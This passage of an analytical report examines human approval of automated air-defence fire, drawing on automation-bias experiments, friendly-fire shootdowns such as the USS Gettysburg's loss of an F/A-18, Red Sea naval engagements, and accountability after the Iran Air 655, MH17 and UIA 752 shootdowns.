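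### Experiments on correcting a machine

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice on identifying aircraft. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by their shape and practised five times with feedback. They then classified ten partly or heavily obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

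Participants in the study with a middling knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers on AI advice. After adjusting for other differences, the estimated chance was 25 percent for them, 20 percent for those who knew least about AI and 16 percent for those who knew most. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not measure mistakes. The participants were also poor at the task, which gave them good reason to take advice. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, and guessing would have given 2.5.

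In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets correctly identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft, compared with 52 percent for the civilians.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI identification in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. About half the advice was wrong, so the rates are roughly twice as high among trials with wrong advice. The paper's statistical model estimates those rates at 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

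The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The figures probably do not support this conclusion. The paper counts 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44 percent with AI advice). Advice that is right at random should contradict a person's first answer only half the time. The "rejections" therefore seem to include cadets who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed. The same problem would make the figures for following bad advice too low, because people who had already chosen the AI's wrong answer could not switch to it.

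The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when they said testing was still under way (4.6 percent). It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues take these results as a sign of well-judged trust, but the adviser was wrong equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets were trusting a description unrelated to its accuracy. Patriot crews in 2003 had also learned to trust a system because their army vouched for it.

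### How far cadets resemble a trained crew

The cadets were about 23 on average, close to the age of the lieutenant who made the decision in the first Patriot shooting of 2003. They had military training, but not as air defence operators. They took a survey of about 12 minutes for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The comparison with civilians is also imperfect, because the civilians had answered three years earlier, in 2022. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making explains the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it.

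Three features of the test probably made it easier to resist bad advice than it would be in a battery:

- Participants identified the aircraft themselves before they saw the recommendation. A Patriot operator usually sees the computer's label first.
- The advice was wrong about half the time. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more errors of this kind with automation that is consistently accurate, and a fielded weapon is right far more often than half the time.
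- Every trial prompted the participant to reconsider. The study did not test whether people act when nothing prompts them, which is what a supervisor in automatic mode has to do.

On the other hand, a trained crew knows its equipment and can ask other units what they see. The experiments therefore give little idea of how often a real crew would stop a mistaken shot. They do suggest that this depends on who the operators are and how the task presents the machine's output.

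The US Navy has studied people much closer to real crews. After the USS Vincennes disaster, it set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress research programme, which used simulated encounters to improve training and displays for ships' combat teams. The Vincennes crew had the opposite problem from the Patriot crews, since they disregarded correct information from their system.

### A check can also stop the right shots

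An operator who refuses more shots protects more friendly aircraft but lets more attackers through. To compare these effects, suppose a system proposes to fire at every silent track flying straight at the base. Among 10,000 tracks with the same mix as before, it will propose shots at 180 hostile aircraft and 49 friendly ones if the two clues are independent. The operators in the table are invented.

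| Operator | Friendly aircraft fired at | Hostile aircraft the operator lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 49 | 0 |
| Refuses 10 percent of wrong shots and no right ones | 44 | 0 |
| Refuses 80 percent of wrong shots and 5 percent of right ones | 10 | 9 |
| Refuses 80 percent of wrong shots and 40 percent of right ones | 10 | 72 |

The third operator saves 39 friendly aircraft and lets nine attackers through. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the attackers carry. The fourth saves the same 39 but lets 72 attackers through, which would be disastrous for most bases.

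Even the fourth operator is useful when attackers are rare. If only two of the 10,000 aircraft were hostile, the system would propose about 50 wrong shots and two right ones. This operator would stop 40 of the wrong shots and, on average, fewer than one of the right ones. The case for a human check is therefore strongest when many friendly aircraft and few enemy ones are flying, as over Iraq in 2003.

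### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026 at first looked like another failure of automated defence. U.S. Central Command blamed Kuwaiti "air defenses". Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said the consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot, but also mentioned a press report that a fighter was responsible.

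That Wall Street Journal report now looks more likely to be right. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) says the newspaper cited three people familiar with initial accounts, who said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three jets. This fits the evidence that one of the F-15Es spun to the ground with its vertical tails missing and that all six crew members survived, which suggests small missiles fired from behind rather than large ones fired from the ground. A video described in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) appears to show the F/A-18 close enough to see its target, though nobody has confirmed it is authentic. The official statement does not rule out a fighter, since fighters are part of a country's air defences.

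The cause is still unclear. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a ground controller might have directed the pilot who fired to the wrong aircraft, and that the pilot then saw what he expected to see. The former pilot thought even this was barely plausible, and said he could imagine one accidental launch but not three.

In June, Iranian state television interviewed three men who said they had bombed a US Army camp in Kuwait from two F-5 jets flying below 50 feet, and had caused the confusion. Binnie (2026) reports their claim in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* and calls the single-fighter account uncorroborated. The men had an interest in taking credit. But if Kuwaiti forces knew that enemy jets were nearby, they had more reason than usual to think an unidentified fighter was hostile.

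No investigation result appears to be public. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, had counted the three US F-15E jets as destroyed by friendly fire. This confirms that the losses were friendly fire but does not explain how they happened.

New Lines Magazine asked whether all three jets could have failed to answer an IFF query. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, as in the invented example, the chance of all three failing together would be 1 in 8,000. A shared cause is much more likely. Perhaps the whole flight had the wrong codes, the fighter never sent a query, or somebody had already declared the group hostile.

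Other pilots have made similar mistakes without an automatic weapon. In 1994, two US F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, even though the pilots had looked at the helicopters first. A congressional review of the Air Force's investigation found failures of command, communication, coordination and identification (Abraham, 2026, *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft*). On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary finding quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026).

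These losses show that having a person aim and fire does not prevent misidentification, even at close range, but they do not show that people make more mistakes than automatic systems. Fighter pilots also have a different job from Patriot or Aegis crews, who usually judge a symbol on a screen and cannot see the aircraft.

### One error against many aircraft

A person may misjudge one aircraft and correctly identify the next, but a faulty automatic rule repeats the same error whenever a friendly aircraft meets its conditions. Suppose a battery's firing criteria accidentally match the approach 20 friendly aircraft fly to an air base one evening. In automatic mode, the system can fire at all 20 unless somebody stops it or it runs out of missiles. An operator who had to approve each shot, and wrongly approved one in 20, would allow one shot on average.

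That comparison is too generous to the operator because it assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of each other. An operator who believes the first wrong label will probably believe the second, because the cause is the same each time. If the reports from Kuwait are right, one pilot made the same mistake three times within a short period. The risk of repeated errors is a reason to consult a different source of information after the first shot, whether a person or the automatic system fired it.

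Automatic fire is especially dangerous to friendly aircraft in formation, because the system may launch at all four aircraft in a group before anyone realises that the first was friendly. When aircraft arrive ten minutes apart, the crew may learn of the first loss and leave automatic mode before the next one comes within range. A commander could reduce the risk by limiting how many targets the system may engage before a person has to renew permission.

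A fault in shared software can affect many batteries at once, while a tired operator endangers only aircraft within range of one battery. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad in 2003, and could have affected many batteries in this way.

A consistent error in an automatic engagement rule is easier to find and correct than an operator's errors. Engineers can run recordings of thousands of friendly flights through the rule, see which ones it would have led the system to fire at, and send a correction to every unit. They cannot do the same with an operator's judgement, which may vary with fatigue, fear and recent radio messages. The advantage disappears if the army leaves the fault in place, as the US Army did with some of Patriot's known misclassifications before 2003.

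### The missing error rates

Armed forces do not appear to have published how often crews shoot at the wrong target in automatic and in semi-automatic mode under similar conditions. Without those figures, both sides of the debate tend to argue from disasters. The public seldom hears about mistakes that were avoided, either because an operator rejected a bad recommendation or because the computer correctly identified a friendly aircraft that an operator was about to fire at.

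A fair comparison of mistaken shots across modes would also count the friendly aircraft within range during each period, and would match periods with similar numbers of attackers and similar communications. Crews tend to choose automatic mode during heavy attacks, when identification is harder in any mode, so a simple count of mistaken shots could make automatic fire look worse than it is. The count could also make automatic fire look better than it is if commanders cleared friendly aircraft from the area first.

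Combat is unlikely to supply enough cases to show whether human approval prevents mistaken shots. Suppose automatic mode produces one mistaken shot for every 20,000 friendly flights, about the rate at which Patriot shot down coalition aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that requiring approval halves that rate. Researchers would then need records of roughly 900,000 flights in each mode to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For each mode, that is more than 20 times the number of flights the coalition made in the whole invasion.

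Simulators can provide more cases, but the tests would have to keep mistakes rare, because a crew that sees a wrong label every few minutes will start checking every label. If one label in 100 were wrong, crews would have to work through about 5,000 engagements to see 50 mistakes. That would take many crews and mostly uneventful shifts, long enough for the operators to get used to a system that is nearly always right.

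## What delegated authority did in the Red Sea, 2023 to 2025

From October 2023, US warships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden shot down missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. *Admiral* (Vergun, 2024) reports that Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then the Navy's director of surface warfare, said US forces had probably not fought like this since the Second World War. The campaign is the largest recent test of authority held aboard ship, but it provides much less evidence about automatic fire because the Navy has disclosed almost nothing about the modes its crews used.

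### What a captain could decide

Under the standing rules on self-defence, a US captain could shoot down a missile heading for his own ship without asking for approval. Defending foreign merchant ships, which made up most of the merchant traffic in the area, normally required authorisation from Washington. The exact rules for the campaign are not public, but captains almost certainly received that authorisation in advance, because Operation Prosperity Guardian, the US-led mission that began in December 2023, existed to protect merchant ships.

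Political leaders kept the decision to strike Yemen itself. President Biden said he had ordered the first US and British strikes in January 2024, and President Trump announced in March 2025 that he had ordered a longer bombing campaign. This division of authority makes sense because the crew of the destroyer USS Carney had nine to 20 seconds to respond to an anti-ship ballistic missile, while planners could spend days on a strike. Shooting down a missile over the sea is also much less likely to widen a war than bombing a port.

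Within a carrier strike group, the admiral delegates further. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) describes how this worked in the strike group of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which entered the Red Sea in December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg directed air and missile defence for the whole group, while an officer on the carrier controlled the defending fighters. Both worked under "command by negation", in which subordinates act on the admiral's known intentions without asking, and the admiral steps in only to stop something.

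Under command by negation, a captain may fire unless a superior intervenes, much as a weapon in automatic mode fires unless someone stops it. But a captain with this authority can still require a person on the ship to approve every launch.

### How much the ships fired

In January 2025, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who led the Navy's surface forces, gave the fullest public count of what US ships had fired in 15 months of fighting. The figures below come from TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*.

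| Weapon | Number fired |
|---|---|
| SM-2 missiles | 120 |
| SM-6 missiles | 80 |
| Evolved Sea Sparrow and SM-3 missiles, combined | 20 |
| Five-inch gun rounds | 160 |

McLane also spoke of 380 separate engagements, according to *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025). That figure equals the 220 missiles plus the 160 shells, so it is probably a count of rounds. A crew may fire two missiles at one target and would rarely fire only one shell, so the number of engagements was probably well below 380. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) cites a Navy chart showing that the Houthis had tried to engage Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. That count may not include attacks aimed at merchant ships.

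Counts for individual ships are less complete. The Navy credited the Carney with 51 engagements in about six months. The ships in the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower's strike group fired 155 Standard missiles, the family that includes the SM-2, SM-3 and SM-6, during a nine-month deployment. The group's aircraft fired another 60 air-to-air missiles, according to TWZ's *770 weapons expended by Eisenhower carrier strike group*. If McLane's count covers the same shots, this group fired at least 70 percent of the Standard missiles. A few crews therefore became very experienced, while crews that arrived later might have had little practice against real attacks.

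### The Gravely's last line of defence

Late on 30 January 2024, the Houthis fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. In its statement, US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2024) did not mention which weapon the ship had used or how close the missile had come.

Four US officials told CNN that the missile came within a mile of the Gravely, closer than any earlier Houthi attack on a US warship, and that the ship stopped it with its Phalanx gun (Bertrand, *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, 2024). No ship had used Phalanx before in the campaign, and destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more. An official who confirmed the episode for Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) declined to say why the crew had needed Phalanx. Jan van Tol, a retired warship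 captain, suggested that the missile might have flown too low for the crew to see it early, or that they might have tried the five-inch gun first and missed.

The Navy has not disclosed whether Phalanx was in automatic mode, though this is plausible, since the missile was seconds away when the gun stopped it. But a missile flying just below the speed of sound would take about 40 seconds to fly from eight miles away to one. If the crew tracked it over that distance, a person had time to order fire. The interception is good evidence for having Phalanx ready when the outer defences fail, but it does not show that the gun had to be in automatic mode.

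Little more is public about the rest of the campaign. Navy Times reported that McLane, citing classification, declined to discuss how the fighting was changing tactics. The Carney's captain told Janes that specialists ashore helped his crew adjust Aegis to changing conditions, including the time of day. Those adjustments probably improved detection, but they don't show who or what fired each shot.

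### The Hessen and an American drone

About four weeks after the Gravely's close call, the German frigate Hessen fired two SM-2 missiles at a drone that turned out to be an American MQ-9 Reaper. Both missiles missed. The ship had just joined the European Union's mission to protect merchant ships. Germany's defence ministry said that the crew had asked allied forces about the drone before firing, that none had claimed it, and that its identity became clear only afterwards.

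Germany does not appear to have disclosed the firing mode either, but the Hessen's crew had time to ask their allies about the aircraft, so they also had time for a person to decide whether to fire. Whoever was flying the Reaper either did not receive the question or did not answer it, and requiring another approval on the ship would not have changed that.

### The Gettysburg fires at its own side

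In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down one American fighter and nearly destroyed another. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, along with three other reports on the Truman group's accidents. It was the most heavily redacted of the four, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). In its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (speaking up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake) on the cruiser.

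The cruiser Gettysburg and the carrier's aircraft had spent little time together. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a planned ten days of joint training at sea shrank to two because the Navy was short of refuelling ships. The Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It reached the Red Sea three or four days beforehand and took no part in planning the group's first strike on Yemen. Shukla says the crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defending fighters and the zones that fighters and missiles would share.

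The cruiser's equipment was also unreliable. In the week before the shootdown, the watch log recorded an average of 11 IFF faults a day. Five more followed in the last five hours, and the crew did not report them to the strike group. Link 16, the data link over which friendly aircraft send their positions and identities, had been failing for weeks.

On the evening of the strike, the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles earlier than the Gettysburg's crew expected. Commanders kept some of the returning jets in the air for extra defence. The decision surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

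The times below are in GMT on 21 December, but it was already 22 December in the Red Sea when the shots were fired. They come from Shukla and Air Force Times, whose accounts differ by about a minute on the time of the first launch.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | The Gettysburg lost Link 16, which returned shortly after 21:00 |
| 21:51 | The strike aircraft were back on the carrier; fighter patrols, refuelling jets and a radar aircraft were still flying |
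| 23:23 | The Gettysburg's crew detected two approaching tracks |
| 23:24 | The crew announced by radio that they were engaging the first track, and fired an SM-2 |
| About 40 seconds later | They fired a second SM-2 at the other track |
| 23:25 | The strike group's lawyer saw friendly markings on a supposed missile; a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us" |

The first track was an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft. It was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its two crew members saw the launch and assumed the ship was firing at a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected, and rescuers recovered both.

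The second F/A-18F was five nautical miles behind, passing 5,000 feet. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile, its motor burned out, passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire. The launches also endangered a helicopter approaching the cruiser's deck, because nobody had warned its crew, who were wearing night-vision goggles.

### Why friendly jets looked like missiles

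The USS Gettysburg had to reduce the coverage of its main radar until shortly before the shots so that the helicopter could land, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar, and a new watch had just taken over in the combat centre. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning. Air Force Times reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

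These two false beliefs reinforced each other. Operators who think no friendly aircraft are flying will suspect any new track, and if they also trust the IFF, they will take the lack of a reply as confirmation that the track is hostile. But a fault in the ship's own equipment can hide the identity of every friendly aircraft in range, which may be why the crew targeted three jets rather than one.

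Some people had better information. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave an early account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it before the Navy published its findings and relied on people who knew parts of the case. In his account:

- An operator on the Gettysburg received a valid encrypted IFF reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. When the radar found the jet again, somebody labelled it a hostile missile.
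- Another operator recognised the jet's radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button. The message got stuck in the computer, and the operator did not follow it up by voice.
- Somebody on the carrier said over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not insist.

Press accounts of the investigation do not confirm all of this, but it fits the investigators' conclusion that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident (quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*).

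Eyer also says that Aegis automatically queries a target before a missile launch and blocks the launch if it receives a valid encrypted reply. That safeguard depends on the reply reaching the right part of the computer. He says the ship's software had faults that could delay IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare messages, and that nobody had told the crew about the faults.

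### A person's decision, probably in a semi-automatic or manual mode

The investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision and wrote that "the decision to shoot was wrong" given all the information available to him. According to Shukla, the engagement involved the captain, the tactical action officer and the officer in charge of anti-air warfare.

None of the published accounts of the investigation gives the Aegis setting, which the Navy may have redacted. Auto-Special seems unlikely, and people most likely approved both launches, because the crew announced a particular track by radio before firing and went through a similar sequence for the second shot.

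If so, the case weakens any claim that human approval is a sufficient safeguard. The investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, the same fault Hawley found among Patriot crews.

A narrow rule written in advance might have worked better. The hypothetical Aegis statement described earlier covers only objects below 1,000 feet and faster than 500 knots, so Aegis would not have fired at either jet under it if the ship's height and speed data were correct. But a captain expecting drones as well as cruise missiles might have activated a second statement for slower targets, which could have covered both jets.

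The crew's standing permission to fire is also unclear. Shukla says the ship fired in self-defence. Eyer writes that the air defence warning was red and that ships therefore had to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". Eyer's description matches weapons free, but a red warning does not by itself put weapons free into effect. If the status was weapons tight, the crew's decision to fire depended on the mistaken belief that the jets were missiles.

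### How far up the blame went

The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his watch team could not help him regain a clear one. But they wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shots.

Under command by negation, the admiral's staff could have stopped the Gettysburg. According to Air Force Times, the staff's battle watch captain did not cancel the engagement or order a ceasefire in the almost five minutes after it was first reported. The investigators thought the admiral himself should have stopped the second shot, a demanding standard given that he had about 40 seconds after the first. But the first jet had contacted the carrier's approach controllers before the Gettysburg fired, so somebody on the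 admiral's own ship already knew it was friendly. That information did not reach the people supervising the missiles.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also accepted some of the blame. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and skills. In 1987, the captain of the USS Stark complained that the investigation of his case had not gone high enough up the chain of command. The Gettysburg investigation did criticise senior officers, but the public cannot tell whether any of them faced consequences.

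The Navy has described the possible penalties but has not said who received which. A senior official told reporters that the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. The official said the action could range from withdrawing a sailor's watch qualification to procedures under military law, and felt no obligation to publish the results. Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaida attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers need to know whom the Navy held accountable.

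Accounts of how Hodges left command seem to conflict. Air Force Times and TWZ say the Navy relieved him in January 2025, which sounds like a dismissal. The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour, and Eyer says he "was not fired". Part of the confusion probably comes from the word "relieved", which the Navy also uses for an ordinary handover. The word appears in the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025), a routine notice of the handover on 30 January. The notice dates Hodges's appointment to February 2023, so he had served almost exactly two years. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) points out that the Navy's statement did not mention the shootdown.

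By contrast, when the Navy relieved the Truman's captain of command after a collision in February 2025, it announced that it had lost confidence in him. Hodges therefore probably left on schedule, though the Navy may have disciplined him privately.

### Repairs and retraining

The Navy told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. One officer said the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting, but only the Gettysburg is publicly known to have shot down a friendly aircraft, so the fault evidently made a mistake more likely without making it inevitable. The Gettysburg's crew also had an incomplete plan, a new watch and little practice with the air wing.

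The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, and a new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for incorporating lessons from such accidents into future training. Shukla reports that flying fell sharply after the incident and that commanders tightened air and missile defence procedures. Guaranteeing that ships will train together is harder. The Gettysburg missed most of its joint training because there were too few refuelling ships, a shortage that new software and better courses will not fix.

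### Successes are easier to see than near misses

Delegation to captains worked well against the attacks it was meant for. No Houthi weapon is publicly known to have hit a US warship in more than 200 attempts, although several hit merchant ships. Requiring captains to ask a distant headquarters before each shot would have been dangerous against the fastest missiles.

The campaign strongly supports letting captains decide, but it provides little evidence about large attacks or whether captains needed automatic fire. Van Tol noted in early 2024 that the Houthi weapons did not seem very advanced, and most of the interceptions announced by then had involved only one or two targets at a time. A practised crew can often handle an attack of that size in semi-automatic mode.

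The public record also covers successes more fully than mistakes. US Central Command regularly announced successful interceptions, but its first statement on the Gettysburg mentioned only the aircraft that the ship had destroyed. In January 2025, the Navy's vice chief, Admiral Jim Kilby, said that the ship had fired on "F/A-18s", in the plural, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy’s vice chief speaks out on friendly fire* (2025). The involvement of a third jet became public only with the investigation, almost a year after the event. If the Gettysburg had stopped before firing at anyone, the public would probably never have heard that its crew had mistaken friendly jets for missiles. Other ships may have had similar episodes.

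Dividing the known mistakes by the number of missiles fired therefore gives a misleading error rate. McLane's count of 120 SM-2s probably includes the two that the Gettysburg fired at friendly jets, or one in 60. Like Patriot's 18 percent, this share depends on how often the enemy attacks. It also leaves out the third jet, because nobody fired at it.

The Navy probably has much of the data needed for a better rate. McLane told Navy Times that tactics instructors were analysing recordings from the Carney and other ships. Kilby said the Navy had opened three inquiries after the shootdown, including one by the Naval Safety Center to collect safety lessons. Analysts would need the number of friendly flights near each ship in each mode, and every case in which a crew labelled a friendly aircraft hostile or prepared to engage it, whether or not anyone fired.

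For each of those cases, the records should give the Aegis or Phalanx setting, the weapons control status, the condition of the IFF and data links, and who stopped the engagement. The Navy could publish the totals after a delay and keep the firing criteria secret. Near misses are probably more common than losses, so these totals could show a difference between the modes long before shootdown counts could.

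## Who was held responsible when airliners were shot down

The US Navy has not said whom it punished for the mistake aboard the Gettysburg. When a missile hits an airliner, foreign courts, investigators and the passengers' governments also demand answers, so the public learns much more about who paid compensation or went to prison. Four such shootdowns between 1988 and 2024 killed 802 people.

All four views on automatic fire assume that someone will be held responsible for a wrong shot. As far as the public record shows, a person fired the weapon in all four cases. That should have made it easier to find someone to hold responsible than if a system had fired by itself.

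### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Military aircraft also used the Bandar Abbas airport. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and his superiors' comments. The ship's tapes recorded what Aegis measured and most of the buttons its operators pressed, so Fogarty could compare the data with what the crew believed.

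| | What operators reported or remembered | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An F-14 fighter | Only the IFF code that air traffic control had given the airliner |
| Height near the time of launch | About 7,800 feet and falling | 12,950 feet and rising |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Route | Leaving the air corridor to attack | Inside the corridor, about three nautical miles from its centre |

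The F-14 label came from a single reply in an IFF mode that only military aircraft use. An operator had left his equipment querying the area around the airport as the airliner flew away, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor checked the timetable and found no matching flight, partly because the combat centre was dark and the schedule involved two time zones, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. One officer said the aircraft might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft remained labelled an F-14.

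Rogers had the authority to defend his ship, the Vincennes. He also told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the US task force from another ship, that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed, but told him to warn the aircraft first. Less had no usable live data link, so he could not check the reports from the Vincennes. His consent added a more senior officer to the decision but no new evidence, which weakens the case for requiring a higher headquarters to authorise firing.

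Rogers held fire at 20 miles because his crew had detected no fighter radar. About a minute and a half later, he turned the firing key. An operator asked for confirmation of the order, received it and pressed the button that authorised firing.

These actions show that people launched the missiles. The section on Aegis doctrine is blank in the released report, so the computer's settings are not public. According to the report, one of the ship's Phalanx guns was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, but the airliner never came within the gun's range.

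### How the US Navy cleared everyone

Fogarty recommended no action against anyone. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, agreed that Rogers had made the right decision on the information he had. But Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who advised Rogers on air attacks, because that officer had passed on reports of a descent without looking at his own screen. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended withdrawing the letter. The defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, withdrew it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

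Crist thought the false report that the airliner was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because Rogers still faced an aircraft that had left a military airfield, was flying straight at him and had ignored his warnings during a gun battle. If Crowe was right, a crew with accurate data might have shot down the same airliner, and the problem lay in what the rules accepted as evidence of hostile intent. Yet Fogarty recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged.

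Crowe put the main blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle, and called the airliner's failure to answer radio warnings negligent. Fogarty's findings weaken both points. The Vincennes had opened fire only about four minutes before the airliner took off. The pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and the ship's warnings did not make clear which aircraft it was calling. Crowe had also described the incident wrongly to the public before he reviewed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had wrongly said the airliner was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its corridor.

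In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. By then, Rogers had received a medal for his service in command of the ship and had retired.

### Malaysia Airlines 17

On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile hit a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. An international investigation team traced the launcher to a Russian air defence brigade. The launcher had crossed into territory held by pro-Russian separatists, who were under attack from Ukrainian military aircraft.

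The launcher seems to have operated without the search radar and command vehicle that normally accompany it. Its crew would have had only a narrow view of the sky, and their IFF could not have identified an airliner. Soon after the shot, a social media page associated with the separatist commander Igor Girkin announced that his side had downed a Ukrainian transport plane, so the crew probably mistook the airliner for a military aircraft. There is no public evidence that the launcher was in an automatic mode.

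Russia denies responsibility and has blamed Ukraine. Investigators never established who was in the launcher or who gave the order to fire. In November 2022, The Hague District Court nevertheless convicted Girkin and two other separatists, Sergey Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko, of murder. The judges convicted the three for their parts in obtaining and deploying the weapon, but did not think any of them had fired it. They acquitted a fourth man for lack of evidence that he had contributed.

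Mistaking the airliner for a military aircraft was no defence, because the court found that the defendants had no right under international law to shoot down any aircraft. It sentenced all three to life in prison in their absence. Girkin later went to prison in Russia, but for criticising the government's conduct of the war in Ukraine.

In February 2023, the investigators reported strong indications that President Putin had approved the supply of the missile system. They judged the evidence too weak for a prosecution, and he had immunity as head of state in any case. In May 2025, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for air travel, found that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft. Two months later, the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible. Russia rejected both decisions and appealed against the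 ICAO ruling to the International Court of Justice.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's air defences were on alert for a counterattack, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq. A Revolutionary Guards unit near Tehran fired two missiles from a Tor launcher at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied involvement for three days, then admitted shooting down the plane and blamed human error.

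According to Iran's accident investigators, the unit had moved that night, and its crew had not realigned the launcher correctly with north. Directions on its display were off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be approaching the city. The operator reported the track to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired less than a minute later, although the procedures required him to wait for permission. On this account, the operator launched both missiles manually.

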